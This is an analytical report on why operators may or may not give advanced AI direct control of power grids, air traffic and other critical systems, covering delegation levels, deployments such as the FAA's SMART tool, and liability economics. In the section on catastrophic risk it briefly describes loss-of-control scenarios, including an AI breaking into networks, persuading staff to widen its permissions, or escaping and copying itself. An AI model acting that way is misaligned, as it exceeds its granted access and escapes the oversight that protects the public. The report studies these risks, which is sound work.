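# Institutional and Incentive Barriers to Giving Advanced AI Control of Critical Systems

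## What does it mean to give an AI control of a critical system?

Power grids, air traffic control, water supply, stock exchanges and nuclear command are critical systems because their failure can kill people or cut off a service that a whole society depends on. Automation has run parts of them for decades. A controller in a power station keeps the steam pressure steady without human input, and an autopilot flies most of a long flight. General-purpose AI is a newer kind of software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth makes them candidates for work that critical systems have so far left to trained people or much simpler automation.

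The operator is the organisation that runs a critical system and decides what an AI may do in it. The human operator is the person at the controls, and the developer is the company that builds the AI model. Delegation means giving an AI the authority to make decisions or take actions that a person or simpler automation used to handle. Some people expect incentives, regulation and organisational caution to keep capable AI out of direct control of critical systems (the restriction view). Others expect operators to hand over control step by step because they benefit from it (the expansion view).

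Lawmakers define "critical" in similar and rather broad terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation Apollo Research, cites the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which covers assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A European Union directive of 2022 lists eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, banking and food. A power company's payroll office belongs to a critical sector under either law, but its failure would not cut off the electricity. Whether an AI controls a critical system therefore depends on where in the company it is used and what it can operate from there.

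### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) distinguishes it from office computing mainly because its logic directly affects the physical world. Engineers can set up such a system in three ways. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output. In a closed loop, the system measures its output and corrects itself to hold a target. In manual mode, people control the system completely.

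Engineers usually describe the layers of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which a team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published in 1992. It sorts equipment and software into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business networks at the top. The table applies the model to a power plant. Its last column draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries.

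| Level | In a power plant | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature and pressure sensors, fuel valves, circuit breakers | Data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that hold steam pressure or turbine speed at a target | Lightweight models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the control system for one generating unit | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
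| 3: site-wide supervision | The store of past readings, maintenance planning for the whole site | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to human operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Purchasing, finance, company computing | Language models and AI agents for business processes, joint analysis of plant and office data |

According to CISA, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The most general systems are therefore mostly used furthest from the machinery.

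The levels also divide authority. In *Excerpt #2*, from his book on industrial cybersecurity, Steve Mustard explains that Williams used levels to limit how much any one part is responsible for, and because lower levels must respond faster. A business plan may look months ahead, while a controller has to react at once. Mustard adds that when failures occur, each level must be able to run without the one above it, and the plant itself must either operate safely without its local controllers or shut down. This is the idea of a fallback, the simpler automation or manual operation that takes over when the AI fails or someone switches it off. NIST recommends a similar sequence, from full automation through a mixed emergency mode to manual operation.

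An AI in the office can control the plant. Mustard describes arrangements in which business software calculates the best targets and passes them down to local controllers, which continue to make the corrections. Suppose an AI at level 4 uses electricity prices to set the plant's output for the next hour. If no person accepts each new target, the AI has direct control, because the controllers open and close the valves to meet the targets it sets.

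The levels are also less separate than they look in a diagram. *Reference Architectures as a Means of Influencing Electric Energy Operational Technology* (Martin, Chanoski and colleagues, 2022) adapts the Purdue model to electricity for a US Energy Department task force, grouping the levels into zones with firewalled buffer networks in between. It notes that the Purdue model was not designed for cybersecurity and assumes an industrial process in one place, whereas a grid's breakers are spread over a wide area. The business side also keeps asking for more data from the plant, and according to the training organisation SANS, technical advances and cost savings have pushed companies to extract more of it. The model is still a good guide to who is supposed to command what, but it is less reliable for showing which connections exist.

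### One breaker, four steps of delegation

A circuit breaker is a switch that stops the current when it opens. Suppose one connects a power plant's generator to the grid, and the temperature readings from the transformer next to it start to climb. If the readings are correct and the breaker stays closed, the transformer may burn. If the sensor is faulty and the breaker opens, the grid loses the plant's whole output unnecessarily.

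In **advisory use**, the AI recommends opening the breaker and gives its reasons. The human operator looks at other instruments, decides, and sends the command. The AI only needs to read data. CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant.

Under **human approval**, the AI prepares a switching command that can now reach the breaker, but the breaker stays closed until the human operator accepts the command. People often call this "human in the loop".

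Under **direct control with a person watching**, the AI carries out commands itself, and a human operator can countermand them. The value of this oversight depends on how quickly a command takes effect. An operator can interrupt a slow reduction in a power plant's output halfway through. But a breaker can disconnect the plant in a fraction of a second, so the operator can only correct the result after the grid has already lost the plant's power. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because trouble can escalate before staff know of it.

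**Direct control without a person watching.** Nobody follows the individual decisions. People set limits beforehand and read the log afterwards.

The last step has been in use for generations. Protective relays, simple devices that trip a breaker when the current exceeds a set value, work this way because no human reacts fast enough to a short circuit. But relays are a poor precedent for giving a general-purpose model the same authority, because engineers can state a relay's rule in one line and test it, and they can do neither for the model.

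Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar scale for critical infrastructure. They would fully automate millisecond load balancing and the prevention of cascading blackouts, with safeguards, but require human approval for restoring service after an outage. The automated tasks are at least as consequential as restoring service and differ only in speed, so more delegation does not always go with lower stakes. They also have a category for people who set goals, safety limits and escalation rules without taking part in individual decisions. Someone has to do that at all four steps, and changing those limits can matter more than moving from one step to the next.

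### What an AI can do, may do, and decides

People arguing about AI in critical systems often conflate three separate facts. Capability is whether the AI could judge correctly when to open a circuit breaker, which test results can help establish. Permission is whether the operator has authorised it to open the breaker. Practice is whose judgement determines what happens to the breaker in routine operation.

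Stix and colleagues also distinguish permissions from affordances, which are the resources and openings through which an AI can affect the world. An AI with no mail account, for example, cannot send mail however well it writes. In the plant, a network route to the breaker is an affordance, and the authorisation to use it is a permission. An AI can have one without the other. If a contractor leaves open a route that no policy allows anyone to use, only the AI's behaviour or some other safeguard prevents it from operating the breaker.

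The control an AI has in practice can also differ from the control it has been granted. Suppose an AI in a control room only makes recommendations, but the night shift has followed every one for a year. Its role is officially advisory, but in practice it decides when the breaker opens, because the staff no longer form their own view. Economists would say that the staff hold formal authority and the AI holds real authority. Conversely, an operator can grant an AI direct control within limits so narrow that it rarely has a choice to make.

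Neither a rising test score nor a rule requiring human approval therefore shows whether people or AI control a system, so test scores alone do not prove the expansion view and approval rules alone do not prove the restriction view.

### Two predictions about operators

The restriction view predicts that even when AI can run critical systems well, operators will limit it to giving advice or acting with human approval wherever a wrong action could kill people or cut off an essential service, because incentives, law and working practice will make giving it more control unattractive or illegal. The expansion view predicts that operators will give AI direct control of those same actions, one function after another, and that the barriers will delay this but not stop it. Both views are predictions rather than recommendations, so someone who dreads direct control can still expect it.

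The best evidence for the restriction view would be an AI that had been shown to do a job as well as the staff, at lower cost, but that operators in several countries still kept in an advisory role for years. A lasting retreat from direct control after an accident would also be evidence. The absence of AI from control rooms is much weaker evidence while the AI is unreliable, because operators would reject an unreliable tool even without any barriers.

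The expansion view would be supported if an operator gave an AI direct control of an action that previously needed human approval. Other supporting evidence would be an operator widening the AI's permissions without new safety evidence, staff approving almost everything it proposes within a second or two, or an operator closing its manual fallback. Announcements and pilot projects are weak evidence. So are the small models that already run inside some level 1 controllers, because they do one narrow task and are more like older automation than a general-purpose system.

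The test is harder than it looks for two reasons. First, someone who expects direct control to expand can always answer "not yet", so that view is hard to disprove unless it includes a date or a rate. The fair comparison is between how fast AI capabilities grow and how fast AI's permissions grow. Second, the answer may differ by sector. Direct control could spread in grid balancing but not in nuclear command, which would make each view partly right.

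Official advice so far leans towards restriction. CISA tells operators to limit active AI control of operational technology without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. But the guidance is voluntary, and in it CISA also expects more devices to have built-in AI for "engineering and modifying control". An operator might therefore hand some control to AI by buying new equipment. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to bring AI into higher-stakes uses. What operators have deployed is better evidence than either this forecast or CISA's advice.

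### Why the setting matters for catastrophic risk

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require an AI with capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others find the whole scenario implausible. Much of the disagreement concerns capability and propensity, which developers shape but nobody can yet measure well. Of the three conditions, operators have the most influence over the deployment environment.

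Bengio and colleagues use "deployment environment" to mean the use to which people put an AI, together with its technical and institutional surroundings. Three features of this environment affect the risk: how critical the connected systems are, what access the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. If a model handles a utility's billing page, an error produces a wrong bill, but if the same model controls the breakers of a whole region, the same kind of error can black out hospitals.

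The sector alone does not determine whether an AI is being used in a high-stakes setting. Stix and colleagues compare an AI that transliterates old documents for an army with one in an active targeting system. Both work for the military, but only the second setting is high-stakes. They describe high-stakes settings as those where a malfunction would do severe damage and where complexity and lack of time would let it spread. Electricity meets both criteria, and Sharma and Pursiainen add that other infrastructures depend on it, so an AI failure there can spread far from where it began. Stix also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the report's agreement with the Apollo study is not independent confirmation. But the reasoning is ordinary engineering and does not assume a hostile AI. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions would remain possible even if developers had solved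 the problem of giving AI the right goals.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a slower process, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control without any AI system resisting them. Their chapter largely leaves this process out. A night shift that follows every AI recommendation is a small example. The AI's permissions don't have to change, and a count of AI systems with direct control would miss this case.

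Restrictions by operators would close off only some of these routes. An AI that can break into networks, or talk an employee into granting wider permissions, might reach a breaker that nobody had put under its control. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI out of critical settings may also mean losing the benefits it could bring there. Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment for one use, direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

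## How much control do AI systems have over critical systems today?

Operators of civilian critical systems have publicly described using AI mostly to forecast demand, look for faults or make recommendations. Most of this AI is older machine learning, trained on past data for one narrow job. General-purpose models at utilities mostly do office work, and a few assist technical staff. At least one utility reportedly lets software reroute power on local lines by itself. Public information is patchy, though, and much of it comes from companies that sell the technology.

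### Electricity

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) reviewed the use of AI in electricity transmission and distribution for the US Energy Department. They found that utilities use generative AI, which includes the models behind chatbots, mainly for business tasks such as customer service. Utilities have used machine learning for longer, to forecast demand and spot faults. The table lists some of their examples, and its last column applies the steps of delegation to each one.

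| Operator | Kind of AI | What it does | Step of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus Energy, UK | Language model | Handles customer enquiries, reportedly 44% of them | No role in running the grid |
| Southern California Edison | Language model that searches company manuals and data | Answers engineers' questions about the utility's telecoms network | Advisory use |
| California Independent System Operator (pilot) | Language model combined with machine learning and fixed rules | Picks out what matters in outage reports and links it to grid and weather data | Advisory use |
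| Southwest Power Pool (in development) | Software that automates grid simulations | Speeds up studies of how new power plants would affect the grid | Advisory use |
| Entergy Louisiana | Machine learning on smart-meter data | Predicts transformer failures and reportedly reroutes power | Direct control of some local switching, if the reports are right |

The California pilot brings a general-purpose model closest to grid operations. Staff at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, have to read many free-form outage reports, often under time pressure. An AI assistant reads these reports and data from the grid's control system, and answers staff questions in ordinary language. It cannot switch any equipment, but it could still mislead an operator. If its summary left out a line that was already down for repairs, the operator might approve a second outage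 and overload the remaining lines.

Entergy Louisiana is the only example in the table where software may act by itself. Stewart and colleagues report that the system has prevented 536 outages and avoided over 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. Those figures come from the utility and the trade press. The system is described as both predicting transformer failures so that crews can replace the equipment, which is advisory use, and rerouting power automatically, which is direct control. Utilities had switches that rerouted power automatically long before they had machine learning, and the published account doesn't make clear whether the model controls the switching or only supplies predictions to an older scheme. The equipment is local, so a wrong decision would black out a neighbourhood, not a region.

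Stewart and colleagues say the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation because a badly trained model could push the grid outside its safe limits. To address this risk, researchers have proposed training a neural network to imitate the slow calculation of how much each power station should produce, then using a second program, built on the physics of the grid, to check each answer before it takes effect. The network can give an answer almost instantly. If operators adopted this, a software check would replace a person's approval. The only commercial product Stewart and colleagues list under "autonomous grid control" is from Google's Tapestry project, and their source is the project's own website.

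In the operation of whole regional grids, AI's stated role is to advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support that gives human operators real-time insights and recommendations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, has published its own white paper on AI in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC on the "tremendous amount of research and new solutions in the marketplace". This is evidence of what vendors are offering, but it gives little indication of what control rooms have accepted.

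*Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, published by Dragos, makes a bolder claim. It reports "serious conversations, and some early deployments" of agentic AI that makes decisions in battery, solar and wind farms. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, usually with a language model at the core. Narrow machine learning has already adjusted physical equipment, such as data-centre cooling, but using an agent to do so would be new. Confirming direct control would require knowing the site, which settings the agent can change, and whether a person approves each change. Dragos also sells industrial cybersecurity, so it could benefit from the impression that the risk is growing. The claim is plausible and worth following up, but it doesn't establish that a general-purpose model controls a power plant.

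Utilities can also acquire AI inside equipment they buy for other reasons. Stewart and colleagues report that the meter company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. These processors can run AI models inside the meter, which could help detect faults and control voltage. Large utilities can test such products on their own equipment and have formal procedures for managing the risk. Small utilities mostly buy what vendors offer and have little power to demand changes. They also face lighter regulation, and Stewart and colleagues think they have probably adopted AI faster as a result.

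### SMART, the AI planner for US airspace

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began using an AI planning tool called SMART on 21 September 2026. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed what the airspace can handle, and then suggests changes. For example, if a thunderstorm is likely to close part of a busy route at five o'clock, SMART might suggest that some flights leave earlier or fly around the storm.

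Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. It is therefore more like the electricity industry's demand forecasts than like chatbots or agents. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the FAA wants the tool to cut delays and cancellations, and does not present it as a safety improvement. Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company that had made similar software for airline dispatchers, is building it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

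AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Airlines are also testing SMART to help choose routes for the flight plans they submit. Both uses are advisory, and both place more people between the AI and the aircraft than advisory use requires.

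So far SMART has changed very little traffic. The FAA credits it with rerouting 180 flights in its first seven weeks, or three or four a day in a system that handles tens of thousands. The reroutes saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to the agency. These figures count the reroutes that went ahead, but the number of suggestions that staff rejected would show more about who decides in practice.

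#### Expansion on day 50

The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period for SMART, which initially covered three airports around Washington. "We slow roll this", Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend even this limited use until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. On 10 November, 50 days into the validation period, the agency extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, which direct high-altitude traffic across the country.

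FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the decision before a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said that validation was still under way and that the FAA had expanded the tool because aviation companies wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. As an example of the possible benefit, he described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around the storm.

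Representative Hank Johnson pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named none, but replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and kept the software separate from the systems controllers use. According to Davis, officials had said earlier that phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system. Representative Rick Larsen told the December hearing that labour groups were contradicting the FAA's assurance that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged.

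SMART is now used in more places but has no more authority than before, since local managers at all 22 centres can still refuse its suggestions. The expansion is therefore weak support for the expansion view. It does count against the idea that organisations can be relied on to be cautious, because the FAA expanded SMART nationally a little over halfway through its own trial period, without a public standard for success. The FAA had less reason to wait than it would with a tool that keeps aircraft apart, because a bad suggestion from SMART should only waste time and fuel, as long as the people later in the process do their jobs.

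SMART's role could change without any announcement that an AI has taken control. Bedford said SMART grew out of the FAA's project to replace its traffic flow system, and the FAA says command centre managers will use the replacement to adjust flight schedules and trajectories. If the agency builds SMART's suggestions into that tool, a manager might put one into effect with a single click, which would move SMART one step from giving advice to taking actions that a human approves.

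### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours after radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* calls it the longest nationwide stop since the September 2001 attacks. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

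Because of the timing, reporters asked about SMART the same evening. Duffy answered that there was "no possible way" it could have played a part (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the two systems that show controllers where aircraft are. Air Space Intelligence also denied any involvement. These denials alone would be weak evidence, particularly within hours of the failure, because Duffy had championed the tool and the company had built it.

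Better evidence came later, in Bedford's December testimony, which Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) covers. Bedford traced the failure to El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician for the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. The router then flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line, and roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds made older equipment unstable.

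L3Harris gives a somewhat different account, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. Duffy has asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and accuses it of withholding network logs, which L3Harris denies. L3Harris would benefit from blaming someone else's software, yet it too blames the routers. The FAA's analysis is still preliminary, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, but the only evidence against SMART is the timing.

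The failure that caused the stop began in another network, so it isn't evidence against using AI in air traffic control or for the limits on SMART. The stop does show a fallback working. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept running, controllers had procedures for unreliable data, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. It also shows that a person can greatly affect air traffic without directing any aircraft. An AI agent that configured routers for a telecoms contractor could cause the same kind of failure, and the contractor would probably record it as an office tool.

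### Water and hospitals

Public evidence allows only a rough estimate of how much control AI has over water systems. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute that covers energy and water in detail. It lists predictive maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and "operational decision making" among the uses of AI in such sectors. The first three normally produce information for staff. The last could mean anything from suggesting actions to a duty engineer to running the pumps, which would give AI much more control. RAND Europe says there is "limited visibility" of where and how operators use AI and how dependent they have become on it, which is one reason for the project.

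In health care, it is hard to tell from the number of authorised devices how much control AI has. Mukkamala writes in *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover* that US regulators have authorised over 1,600 medical devices with AI. He runs a security company, Securin, and gives no source beside the figure. Even if the figure is right, an authorisation only allows a manufacturer to sell a device and does not show how hospitals use it. Software that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray for a doctor counts the same in the total as a device that adjusts a patient's treatment by itself would.

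Mukkamala reports that the decision-support system of eSanjeevani, India's telemedicine service, helped in 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025. In 12 million of them, about 4%, the AI recommended a diagnosis. That would be advisory use on a very large scale. How often doctors departed from the recommendation would show whether it was advisory in practice or whether they had in effect delegated the diagnosis to the AI.

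He also writes that around 81% of North American utilities use "AI-related technologies". That category would include both a utility with a customer chatbot and one that lets AI open its breakers. A survey could help decide between the restriction view and the expansion view by asking utilities which equipment an AI can operate, whether a person has to approve each action, and whether staff can still run the system without AI.

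### Adoption and safeguards

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They say AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe, but few guardrails have emerged. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and point out that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want resilience measures now, before AI is so deeply embedded that reversing course becomes too expensive.

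Other evidence also suggests that safeguards are lagging behind adoption. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and did not expect standards to keep up with adoption. RAND Europe says there is no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. The FAA expanded SMART nationally before its validation period ended. CISA's December 2025 guidance is voluntary.

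The claim that AI is becoming essential is harder to support, because most of the deployments that operators have described are pilots, forecasts or office tools. But an operator can depend on AI without giving it control. If a grid operator scheduled its power stations from an AI forecast for ten years and let its forecasting team shrink, it could not plan the next day without the AI, even though the AI never operated a breaker. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene, which would turn this dependence into something close to control.

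They also note that the dependence runs both ways, since AI needs data centres, and data centres need electricity, water and telecoms. Stewart and colleagues describe the grid's side of this loop. A data centre's demand depends on its computing workload rather than the weather or the time of day, which makes the grid harder to plan and gives utilities another reason to buy AI planning tools. The loop also complicates fallback plans, because an operator that relies on a cloud-based tool might lose it in a large blackout, just when staff are trying to restore power and have the least time to relearn how to work without it.

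## Do operators have good reason to hold capable AI back?

Self-interest may explain why operators of critical systems mostly use AI for advice. A power company that blacks out a city faces lawsuits, repair bills and angry regulators, and it can lower that risk by keeping its staff in control of the circuit breakers. If the same reasoning applied to far more capable AI, operators would hold it back even without new laws. Self-interest works well as a safeguard against accidents an operator could pay for, but much less well when the damage would cost more than the company is worth.

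### The case that caution pays

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for trusting these incentives in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing an AI method from building a product with it, and both from getting organisations to use the product. Adoption is especially slow where errors have serious consequences, partly because testers can't foresee every condition a complex model will meet. The paper's example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its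 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in old records revealed the doctor's own diagnosis. That input can't help the tool warn doctors in time, because a useful warning has to come before the prescription.

The case is good evidence that tests can mislead, but weaker evidence that serious errors slow adoption, because hospitals were using the tool before the flaw was known. The tool only advised doctors, who could still recognise sepsis themselves, and this limited the damage.

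Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. That is a long delay in adopting newer methods, but a utility that already runs complex software may not be as slow as a court or a child protection agency.

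Experience also builds up slowly when mistakes can kill. A game-playing program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliable performance in less critical work before they trust an AI with consequential decisions. They write that companies will be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without people, but that the added risk will hold them back. They expect most of this restraint to come from market forces, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

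Narayanan and Kapoor see only a small role for human approval of each action, so their position differs somewhat from the restriction view. They think requiring approval usually removes so much of the benefit that staff start approving actions without checking them, or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer to keep control through audits, monitoring, limits on access and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. An AI that ran a plant's boilers under those safeguards would still have direct control, since nobody would approve each action. Someone could therefore agree with their whole argument and still expect AI to open circuit breakers.

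#### Safety races and the exceptions

Competition can push companies to neglect safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can stop this, as it did for American meatpackers, mines, steamboat companies and garment factories. These companies could neglect safety because the harm from accidents fell on workers or customers, until regulation made the companies responsible through inspections, standards or liability. Narayanan and Kapoor think something similar is already happening with self-driving cars, where Waymo has done better than the less cautious Cruise and Uber.

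They contrast this with social media, where companies have had less reason to be careful because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Critical systems fall in between. Everyone notices a blackout, but its cause can be disputed for weeks, as happened when the FAA and its contractor gave different accounts of November's ground stop. An operator that can plausibly blame a supplier expects to pay for fewer of its accidents.

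Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics. They concede that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, since "it might take down civilization with it". They also acknowledge that an AI might escape from an inconspicuous company and copy itself, but they consider such catastrophes speculative.

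### What the critics dispute

The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of the argument about slow institutions, but objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology or what the world will look like in 50 years. That objection matters to whether AI will transform human life, but the post still concedes much about what operators will do, because operators are institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to what they consider the median outcome, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

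Two of the post's other objections are more relevant to critical systems. It argues that AI is better compared to smartphones and search engines, which spread in years, than to electricity. It also reports that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote about 90% of its own code, and takes this as a sign that building applications now requires much less human work. If so, a vendor could write control software for a power plant far sooner than the essay implies, though showing that the software is safe might still take as long as before.

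The chess example in *AI is Not Normal Technology* is harder to answer. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the post, adding a person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most work. The post replies that AI has also overtaken people at predicting protein shapes, where speed was not the obstacle.

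If people stop improving AI decisions in control rooms, as they have in chess, keeping a person involved will add cost without adding safety, and operators will have a self-interested reason to remove that person. But blackouts are too harmful for a grid operator to learn from a million of them, as a chess program can from lost games. The essay's case for caution is therefore strongest while the AI's reliability is in doubt. It weakens as the AI proves reliable, at a rate that depends on how much the operator stands to lose.

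### A model of the operator's choice

Suppose delegation brings an operator a benefit *B* each year, and adds a yearly probability *p* of an accident that does harm *H*. The operator has to pay a share *s* of the harm, but it cannot pay more than its assets, *A*. If it cares only about its expected profit, it delegates when

*B* > *p* × (the smaller of *sH* and *A*).

Society as a whole gains only when *B* > *pH*.

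The table takes an operator with assets of $5 billion that would gain $20 million a year from delegation.

| Accident | Yearly probability | Harm | Share the operator owes | Expected yearly loss to society | Expected yearly loss to the operator | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecked power station | 1 in 10 | $1 billion | All | $100 million | $100 million | Refrains |
| The same, with most costs falling on others | 1 in 10 | $1 billion | One tenth | $100 million | $10 million | Delegates |
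| Regional disaster | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | All, but it can pay only $5 billion | $100 million | $5 million | Delegates |

The expected loss to society is $100 million a year in every row, five times what the operator gains. In the first row, the operator would bear the whole loss, so it holds the AI back. The second row shows the kind of problem that Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to solve. If the operator had to pay for all the harm, it would be careful again. In the last row, the law already holds the operator responsible for all the harm, but the operator can lose only $5 billion, so 95% of the harm falls on other people.

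Private caution is therefore weakest against the largest harms. This operator can never lose more than $5 billion, so an accident with a yearly probability below 1 in 250 will not deter it, however much harm the accident would do. For a $100 billion disaster, society would want the yearly probability to be below 1 in 5,000. If the probability is between those two figures, the operator will give the AI control even though society can expect to lose by it. A few years without an accident could not show whether an AI's risk is below either figure.

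The same limit affects how much the operator spends on safety after it delegates control. Suppose keeping trained staff ready to take over would cost $10 million a year and halve the chance of the regional disaster. Society's expected loss would fall by $50 million a year, but the operator's would fall by only $2.5 million, so it would let the staff go.

Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for very large companies is also too narrow. A company's incentive to hold AI back depends on how much harm it could do compared with what it owns. A company with $50 billion in assets would expect to lose $50 million a year from the regional disaster and would hold the AI back, but a small utility or maintenance contractor connected to the same grid would have even less to lose than the operator in the table. If small utilities have adopted AI faster, as Stewart and colleagues suspect, the companies with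 the weakest incentives to hold it back may be the first to use it.

Real companies differ from this one. Many are more careful because they fear bankruptcy more than the calculation justifies, while others are less careful because they underestimate *p*. The model also fits public bodies poorly. The FAA, for example, cannot go bankrupt, and the consequences it fears are mostly political. If an AI caused fewer accidents than the staff it replaced, *p* would be negative and both the operator and society would gain from delegation.

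### Liability that exceeds the operator's assets

Economists call this limit the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only what it owns.

Shavell also analysed how much care such a company would take. Let *x* be what it spends on care, and *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. Society does best when the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. But a risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident it causes, and whose assets *A* are less than *H*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. Each dollar spent on care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care.

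A state can hardly close the company that supplies its electricity, because people need power the day after a disaster. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), the Californian utility, went through bankruptcy after the Camp Fire of 2018 (Colman, *AI could make power grid more efficient*, 2026), and it still supplies electricity. Uber, by contrast, could sell its self-driving unit and leave the business.

A company's incentive to be careful depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability it pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care lets it escape liability. But the negligence rule does less to discourage the risky activity itself, since a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

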